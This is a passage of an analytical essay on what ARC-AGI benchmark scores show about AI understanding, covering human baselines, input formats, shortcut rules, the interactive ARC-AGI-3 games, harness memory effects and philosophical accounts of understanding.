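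Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, though it agrees that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that ARC may measure only a talent for one kind of puzzle. Chollet himself did not present his definition as the only correct one, and he noted that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

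Chollet's claim is also narrower than the one critics of neural networks have drawn from ARC. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the difficulty that large neural models have with ARC as expected, because nothing in their structure makes them systematic. By Chollet's definition, a low score means that a system learns new things inefficiently. The score is weak evidence of how well the system grasps what it has already learned. A person can understand French grammar very well and still be slow at unfamiliar puzzles.

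### Five years of low scores

For a long time the puzzles were very hard for machines, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2*. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private test puzzles. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000 times, but the best score rose only to about 34%. The winner of the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with a program that adapted to each puzzle during the test.

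In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% of a separate test set at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort. The table shows how it and other systems scored on both benchmarks in May 2025.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
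| ARChitects (winner, 2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (2020 competition) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5% as noise, so in effect every system scored zero on the new puzzles.

These figures are the critics' best evidence. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 25% of ConceptARC, a set of even easier puzzles in the same format, while people solved 91%. The drop in o3's score between the two ARC-AGI benchmarks is also suspicious, because a system that had learned to find rules in general should lose some accuracy when the rules get harder, but o3 lost nearly all of it.

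A less damning explanation for a steep drop, also raised about the Tower of Hanoi, is that errors compound over several steps. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the one before. If a puzzle had five such steps and a system got each right 53% of the time, it would solve the puzzle only 4% of the time (0.53⁵). People find the new puzzles harder too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a third version made of interactive games, reports that people take an average of about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, ten times as long as on the older ones. Still, people solve most of them, while the models solved almost none in May 2025.

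The scores then rose. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The earlier low scores may have revealed limits of the systems tested, but they did not reveal a permanent limit of neural networks.

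### How well people do

Defenders of the models object that "easy for humans" is an exaggeration. The claim rests partly on two people who scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test. A larger study by LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. By that standard, the 2024 competition winner was not far below the human average, and o3-preview was above it.

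For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person and paid them a bonus for each puzzle they solved. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all the candidate puzzles. On the puzzles the researchers selected for the final set, they solved 66%, or 75% if the results are averaged by puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) emphasises instead that at least two people solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The designers guaranteed this by discarding puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. Individual scores could still be quite ordinary. If five people each had a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 95% of the time. The 100% shown beside the models' scores is therefore a panel's score, and comparing it with a single model's score makes the gap between people and models look wider than it is.

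The designers also favoured people by keeping puzzles that people had shown they could solve and by following the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI". Puzzles chosen this way can show that a gap exists, but the size of the gap depends partly on the choice, much as the ten errors in Marcus's unicorn picture depended on his picking a bad one.

None of this accounts for the 3% score. A model as able as the average person tested should have solved about two thirds of the puzzles.

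### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

People see a puzzle as coloured shapes, but a language model usually receives rows of digits. If black is 0 and grey is 5, the new grid in the example above reads 0 0 5, then 5 0 0, then 0 5 0. This is harmless in a small grid, but in a grid with twenty columns, each cell comes twenty numbers after the one directly above it, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes scattered digits. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the puzzles become much harder for people too when written this way.

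The researchers suspected that models fail mainly because they cannot see what is in the grids, and tested this with models that accept pictures. Usually, the model looks at all the pictures and answers. In this test, it first described each picture in words without seeing the others, then used the descriptions to help find the rule. A description of one picture cannot reveal a rule that depends on comparing several, so any gain should come from better perception.

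On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On a different test, in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up, the score of a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. The weak model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had a better model's descriptions of the pictures.

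Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. This figure probably overstates the problem, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid might have failed to find the rule anyway, and their Mini-ARC results suggest that this happened often. In a sample of 50 puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. The net drop of 15 perception errors therefore produced only 7 more correct answers, along with 8 more reasoning errors.

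Another reason not to apply the 80% to the official ARC scores is that Wang and colleagues used pictures, while nearly all ARC evaluations, including the ones in the table, use text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on ConceptARC. At medium effort and without tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text and 5.6% as pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. Text is an unnatural format for people, but these models do far better with it, so it may have made them look more capable. Text could still make vertical lines and other shapes harder to detect, but nobody has shown that this accounts for most of the failures on ARC-AGI-2.

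### The intended rule and the shortcut

Beger and colleagues, who work with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute, also asked the models to state the rule they had found. They then sorted the rules into those the designers intended, unintended ones that still fit the examples, and ones that didn't fit, so that finding a rule could be judged separately from applying it.

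One puzzle removes the top and bottom objects from a stack and keeps the rest. Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the value of their colour codes and remove the first two. This fits the examples only by accident, because the designers assigned digits to colours arbitrarily, and Gemini's answer was wrong. In another puzzle, the output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude looked for the least frequent numbers, sorted them and took the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, so an ordinary test would have counted it as a success.

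The table gives the results when the models could reason at medium effort and run programs. The second column is a percentage of the correct answers, and the others are percentages of all 480 puzzles.

| Model | Correct grids from text | Of these, rule unintended or wrong | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rule from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
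| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules when the puzzles were given as text, and understated it when they were given as pictures. Gemini found the intended rule for four times as many picture puzzles as it solved, which is a good example of competence without performance.

People solved 73% of the same puzzles on their first attempt, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The contrast with o3 is less certain than it seems, because the rules for another 19% of those answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People therefore solved between 54% and 68% of the puzzles with the intended rule, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were the intended ones. For o3 the figure is at most 55%, so people may have been much better or no better at all. People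 also saw pictures rather than digits, and might have used number tricks too if given digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a high score on the text version doesn't establish that a model reasons with the concepts that people use.

Beger and colleagues ran a small follow-up that supports this. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 79% to 65%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from 23% to 15%. They think the model had become tuned to the digits through training on ARC puzzles, much as GPT-4 was tuned to the ordinary alphabet. Tokenization could also contribute, since a tokenizer may split rows of punctuation differently from rows of digits. Either way, the model kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so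 most of its ability there did not depend on the digits.

*PotARCin*, from the same group, applies the idea of potemkin understanding to ARC. Besides solving a puzzle, a model has to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct output for 84% to 89%. These three models and two others passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

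Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. To check whether testing different uses of a rule reveals failures that repeating one test would not, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with a single test repeated five times. When the researchers left out the test of inventing examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of these failures seem to come from general unreliability, and few from a rule that the model can use in one way but not in another.

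They also report that when a model had written a correct program but made a mistake elsewhere, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. They call this direct evidence of potemkin-like failure. But a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the two could agree only when a faulty program had passed its checks. The low agreement therefore shows little beyond the fact that the models made mistakes on rules they had written down correctly. That is a real inconsistency, but people make such mistakes too, and no one has given the five tests to a group of ordinary people.

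The most worrying result comes from 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training. The five models passed all the extra tests on these puzzles only 1% to 8% of the time, and wrote a correct program for 6% to 25% of them. The new puzzles are probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so memorisation probably does not explain the whole drop.

### Networks that know only grids

For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates ARC-style puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of eight large models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It had therefore often either found a method that worked for only some of the grids or applied a good rule unreliably.

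The researchers also trained a network called VARC from scratch, using only the examples from these puzzles and no text. It has 18 million parameters, about 1,500 times fewer than the Qwen model. For each puzzle, VARC learns a list of numbers meant to represent the rule, then uses the list to turn a new input into an output. It cannot attempt a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

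With three examples per puzzle, VARC solved 17.6% of the test grids, while Qwen3-32B, a large model from an earlier generation, solved 10.5%. With 24 examples per puzzle, VARC solved 77.4% of the grids, including all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. All the large models scored far lower than that, but they had seen only three examples per puzzle.

VARC's success shows that a system can do very well on ARC-style puzzles without being able to do anything else, so nobody would conclude that it understands the world better than Qwen3.5-27B. The success doesn't show that VARC is merely memorising, since the test grids were new. Its internal lists tend to be similar for puzzles that require the same operation, such as extending an object's edges, even when the puzzles look different. VARC may well grasp these operations, though only in a very narrow way.

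Chollet's definition fits this case well because it distinguishes intelligence from skill gained through more experience. Eight times as much experience raised VARC's score from 17.6% to 77.4%. By that definition, a person who manages with three examples is more intelligent than a network that needs 24, even if the network scores higher.

The definition is much harder to apply to the large models, because outsiders do not know how much experience the models have had with the puzzles. *PotARCin* mentions reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published a training set for the purpose. But several research groups have also written programs that generate ARC-style puzzles, so the benchmark no longer meets his condition that nobody should be able to produce practice material at will. *ARC-AGI-3* states that no previously learned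 heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, but GPT-5.2's trouble with unfamiliar symbols suggests otherwise. Without a figure for experience, a score of 98% measures only skill at the puzzles, and Chollet argues that skill alone does not measure intelligence.

### Whether the standard moved

Defenders of AI often complain that critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet answered in 2019 that no task shows intelligence unless it consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. That answer works for chess, but he designed ARC to be a task that does consist of acquiring such skills. ARC's makers could not have used the same defence if they had dismissed it once machines could solve it.

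Chollet predicted that if a system solved ARC at a human level, people could program it just by showing it a few examples, for a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove wrong, especially if the puzzles could be solved with unintelligent shortcuts.

The later versions of ARC were to some extent planned before o3 succeeded on the first, rather than improvised in response to high scores. In 2019, Chollet had already proposed adding new puzzles and letting solvers experiment interactively. When he and his colleagues looked back at the 2020 competition, they found that the entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of possible rules until one fits. This was a main reason for the second version, which they began to develop in late 2021, three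 years before o3's success. When o3-preview succeeded, Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough".

The account of what the puzzles measure has changed, however. In 2019 it was "general fluid intelligence". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, now says on its *Leaderboard* that the first two versions "measured passive fluid intelligence". The word "passive" narrows the claim, and it was added after the machines had improved. ARC Prize also emphasizes the cost of each solution. This is less of a change, since Chollet mentioned efficiency in computation and energy as possible additions in 2019, but his definition counts knowledge and experience, not dollars. Cost is also a weak basis for criticism, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and Mowshowitz puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's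 cost at $0.52 per puzzle, compared with $20,000 for o3-preview's best result.

Other participants have been less explicit about what would change their minds. Mitchell's group was already asking for a robust grasp of concepts, beyond correct grids, in 2023, when GPT-4 still did badly. But the five extra tests came later, when ARC-AGI-1 was nearly solved. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* treats techniques that make networks more systematic as patches, which seems to let it discount almost any success. On the other side, AI companies present rising ARC scores as progress in reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note. If low scores were mostly due to poor perception, some of the rise may be due to better perception.

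Critics who now say that high ARC-AGI-1 scores are not evidence of understanding also have to say that the low scores of 2020 to 2024 were not evidence against it. This follows from probability theory, because if a correct answer is equally likely with and without understanding, then so is a wrong answer, and neither is evidence about understanding.

Success can be weak evidence of understanding while failure is strong evidence against it, but only if systems with understanding hardly ever fail. Suppose a system without understanding solves half the puzzles, as the brute-force programs did between them, and one with understanding solves 99%. A failure is then 50 times as probable without understanding as with it (0.50/0.01), while a success is only about twice as probable with understanding as without it (0.99/0.50). If a system with understanding solves only 64%, as the average person does,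 the ratio drops to 1.4 for a failure and 1.3 for a success.

Those ratios are for a single puzzle, and a whole test contains many. If a system solves 3% of 120 puzzles and people solve about two thirds, the system has probably not found most of the rules, unless something like the text format caused nearly all of its failures.

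## ARC's interactive games and the scores of 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. Earlier versions of ARC gave every solver the same few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves, so the test also measures how well they gather evidence.

Nothing in the games moves until the player acts. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which is a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A language model receives the grid as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game.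 Your goal is to win."

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 of the easier ones and kept 110 private, 55 for its competition and 55 for testing commercial models. The official scores come from the second set of 55.

### What a score below 1% means

The score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish a level. At launch, the formula was

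level score = (human actions / model actions)², with a maximum of 1

If the human took 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Actions used to find out what the keys do count in full, but thinking does not count. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In April the foundation switched to a more typical player, such as the third-best of five who finished the level, and raised the maximum score to 1.15.

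Later levels also count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score for the first level, and so on. Suppose that a model finishes the first level of every six-level game, taking three times as many actions as the human, and never finishes a second level. It has solved a sixth of all the levels, but its score is (1/3)²/21, or about 0.5%. This happens in practice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ar25 and scored 0.15% for the game.

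To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. That is right for the level itself, which would have earned about 4% at most, but a stopped model also loses the levels that follow. If a model needed 60 actions to work out the first level of a six-level game, where the median human needed 10, and then played as well as the human, it would score about 95% without the cutoff and zero with it.

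OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% doesn't mean average human performance either. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two out of ten people solved each one, as with the panel score for ARC-AGI-2.

The models' scores at release were still very low, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37%. In the April version of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.26% to 0.20%. Neither change to the formula could lower a score, so something else must have changed too. Rankings based on scores this close to zero mean little.

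### Three patterns of error

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games played by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote a solution to each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns.

The most frequent failure was to detect what an action did without working out what the action was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had detected that another key applied the paint. It never concluded that it should turn the bucket before dipping it, and it scored zero.

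The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, a game about combining keys, might be Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In other cases the models identified games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules from those games.

The third pattern was to win a level without learning how the game works. The first level of ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 mistook clicking for a command that teleports the active character, but still finished the level in 37 actions. It took this theory into the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push them. The theory became a rule that clicking on a target fills it, and Opus kept clicking. It scored 2.04% for the game.

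Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but did not commit to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis is likely to strengthen the case of critics who say that such models match patterns rather than build causal models of the world.

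### Reasoning as evidence

A model could fail the second level of ka59 because it slipped, misread the grid, ran out of actions or had the wrong idea of the game. Its written reasoning helps to separate these causes, because a model that understood the game but played it clumsily would usually state the right rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model fails the level with probability 0.95 if it hasn't understood the game and 0.5 if it has. The failure alone then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favor of the model not having understood the game. Suppose also that a failing model writes down a wrong rule with probability 0.6 if it hasn't understood the game and 0.1 if it has. The failure and the wrong rule together then give a ratio of (0.95 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.1), or 11.4.

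The reasoning also changes how much evidence of understanding a success provides. Judging by the score alone, Opus appears to have understood the first level of ka59.

But a model's written reasoning may not determine its moves, just as the letter-counting models held a correct count that their answers did not reflect. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test that produced its score, so ARC Prize collected its reasoning from separate games, in a mode meant to draw out explicit descriptions. The analysts knew the solutions and were looking for errors, and they did not publish how often each pattern occurred. They also did not compare the models with people thinking aloud. Someone playing ls20 for the first time might well say that it looks like Breakout, then drop the idea after a few moves.

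A more serious doubt concerns what the models could remember.

### A player that forgets its reasons

A model needs software around it, called a harness, to pass it each grid, keep its notes and carry out its actions. OpenAI examined the foundation's harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most its last 42 grids.

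Such forgetting could explain some of the errors in the 160 games. A player who forgot the reasons for each move would also keep trying to work out what kind of game it was, as GPT-5.5 did. In the second level of ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, then began making up rules about punching holes. If the same limit applied, it had lost most of the evidence from earlier moves by then. Forgetting explains ka59 less well, because Opus held on to one theory for too long in that game.

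OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced roughly a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which it had never got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI had an interest in the result and did the testing itself, but both runs used the same model and games, so neither better training nor easier games can explain the difference.

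### Two scores for one model

The table shows the scores in order of testing. The official harness, now called the Standard harness, keeps only whatever notes a model writes. The last column gives results with a harness that also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning and history kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
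| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Opus 5's result dates from 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that Opus 5 finished five public games no earlier model had beaten. ARC Prize published Astra's two scores on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize obtained the higher score using what it calls a Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's features for managing memory.

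With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose with the amount of reasoning it did before each move, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at all of these settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with the reasoning effort set to none. At that setting, Astra should have little private reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. Without the adapter, Astra seems to have used much of its reasoning to rediscover what it had already learned.

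OpenAI presented the 99.9% as a sign that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW corrected its own coverage and calls 62.7% against 7.8% the fair comparison. It adds that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave the score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.99%. The foundation's table lists 98.6% for the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one run to the other.

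TNW's choice is sensible for comparing companies' models, but the Standard harness does not measure a model on its own either, because somebody decided what it would delete. A chess player who had to leave the room after every move and continue from a few scribbled notes would lose more games, but not because they understood chess less well. The adapter gives better conditions for finding out whether a model can grasp an unfamiliar game, provided that it contains no help with the games themselves.

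Chollet made much the same distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", and asks companies to state their settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores, and says it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

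### A harness made by hand

The foundation had strict rules about harnesses because a designer can build their own understanding of the games into one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a trial of Opus 4.6 that supports this. Researchers built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the foundation then tested them on all the public games. Duke University's harness let the model write programs to search and reorganise its record of play. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

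The Decoder describes TR87 as a game the designers knew and BP35 as one they did not, and *ARC-AGI-3* likewise concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 is not one of the three games that the researchers were working on. If they hadn't seen it, the harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game and failed on another, perhaps only because BP35 was harder. Either way, two games are too few to show whether success carries over to unseen games. It is clearer that the zero on TR87 did not reflect what Opus 4.6 could do once it had a way to search its own past.

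Opus 5 has since gained even more from outside software. Strands Agents, which makes tools for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 finished every level and scored 99.95% with Strands' general-purpose harness. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness that did the same. Strands Agents tested its own product, presumably on the public games, since the foundation keeps the others secret. The public games had been online for months, and nobody can tell how much the designers had learned from them without an independent run on the private games.

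### Why the scores rose

Memory handling explains part of the rise. Keeping the reasoning and history added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra. But it cannot explain why Astra scored 55 points more than Sol on the same Standard harness. With better memory handling, the gap was about 60 points, even though Sol played the easier public games. Astra also scored 62.7% under conditions in which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, so those conditions did not make success impossible. Newer models may write better notes to themselves, which would help them on the Standard harness, but a model has to recognise what matters in the game to write useful notes.

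The main evidence that the models gained understanding is how they now play. R&D World reports that in the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Luck can't explain this, because the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state. Opus 5 had already described some of the games in algebra and worked out equations for reflections. A player who finishes new levels in so few actions must be able to predict what most actions will do, and a world model would provide those predictions. No one has looked inside Astra for a world model, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model.

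*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) argues instead that models fail mainly because they receive the grid as numbers and cannot see its shapes. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions. Given only the numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without reaching the goal. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24, and when it also had a description of the scene and could run code, it needed 6.

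Each of these conditions had a single trial, so the differences may be partly due to chance. In a second comparison on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots and succeeded in 6 actions with a briefing. But the briefing also explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which players of ARC-AGI-3 are meant to discover for themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's only problem was seeing the screen correctly.

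Banwait also built a complete system around a small open model, and its results fit the paper's title poorly. On the public games, adding the system's automatic description of the scene raised its score by only 4 points, from 59.4% to 63.5%. On the competition's private games it scored 16.53, far above the 1.21 of an earlier prize winner, but that earlier entry used an older model. A table in the paper also lists GPT-5.5 at 99.99% with a provider's adapter, which would mean that memory handling accounts for nearly all of the score. This entry is probably a mistake, because in OpenAI's own test the score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol rose only to 38.3%, and 99.99% is the figure OpenAI published for Astra.

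The remaining explanation is that companies trained their models on games of this type. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but companies can still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or not, with the first two versions of ARC. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote that the digit 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is ARC's colour code, which was not in the prompt.

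Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed while the games were public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. That was about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3, and a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had shown on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game may be an exception, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few of the ARC games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC score suggests.

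Practice of this kind would count against a model under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it matters less for whether the model understands the game it is playing. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns a new one faster, but still has to work out its rules.

In one of Ning's puzzles, however, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had seen none of their effects, so it must have recognised a familiar type of game and assumed the usual rules applied. GPT-5.5 did the same when it mistook ls20 for Breakout, but Opus 5 happened to be right.

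## Whether competence that does not show in behaviour counts as understanding

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at ARC's public games when it could keep its reasoning and history than with the official harness. Perhaps it already had the understanding it needed but couldn't show it under the official harness. Or perhaps a model that can't play a game doesn't understand it, whatever the reason. More testing would not settle this, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about what counts as understanding.

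### An ability or a structure

The philosophers Alison Hills (2016) and Henk de Regt (2017) defended versions of the view that understanding is a reliable ability. Hills describes understanding why something is so as cognitive control, a set of abilities that show mastery of the link between a fact and the reasons for it. Someone who understands why bread rises can explain it and say what will happen without yeast. If understanding consists of such abilities, failing at tasks they should cover is part of what it means to lack understanding.

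The best argument for this account is that it fits the reasons people care about understanding. We want engineers to understand bridges because they will then do well with bridges they haven't seen before. An inner structure that never affected their work would be no use to us. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

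The account needs a way to determine the proper range. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes from this that they don't understand multiplication. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the related problem of how far a system can depart from the human pattern of successes and failures and still count as having the same capacity.

On the other account, understanding is an inner structure that tracks how a domain works, and behaviour is only evidence of it. The best argument for this account is that success can come from something other than that structure. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but by using the actors' names, and replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed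 its answer.

Queloz and Beckmann also imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a medical test whether to trust it here, because this patient may be unlike the cases in the test. Only something that stays the same from case to case can give her reason to trust the model in a new one, so she needs to know about the model's internal process.

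### Closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a task that is difficult for both accounts. A line of Python code such as

print(str(str(str(123

needs four closing brackets, and the model has to supply them. The researchers tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. All of them got the number right when the line needed one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models never got it right when the line needed four.

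The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, components that pick up information from earlier in the text and push the answer towards particular tokens. Most of the useful heads were reliable for only one number of brackets, but a few were reliable for several. In CodeLlama-7b, one of the 1,024 heads was right almost every time, slightly more often than the whole model, which was right 96% of the time. GPT-2 XL had no head that was reliable for all four numbers, and only one that was reliable for three.

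Rai and colleagues used labelled examples to rank the attention heads by reliability, then multiplied the output of the best ones by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads raised its accuracy on lines needing three or four brackets from 0% to about 100%. The boost could not have supplied the answer, because it was the same however many brackets the line needed. But the test lines differed only in the number they contained, so the heads may work for this template but not for brackets in general.

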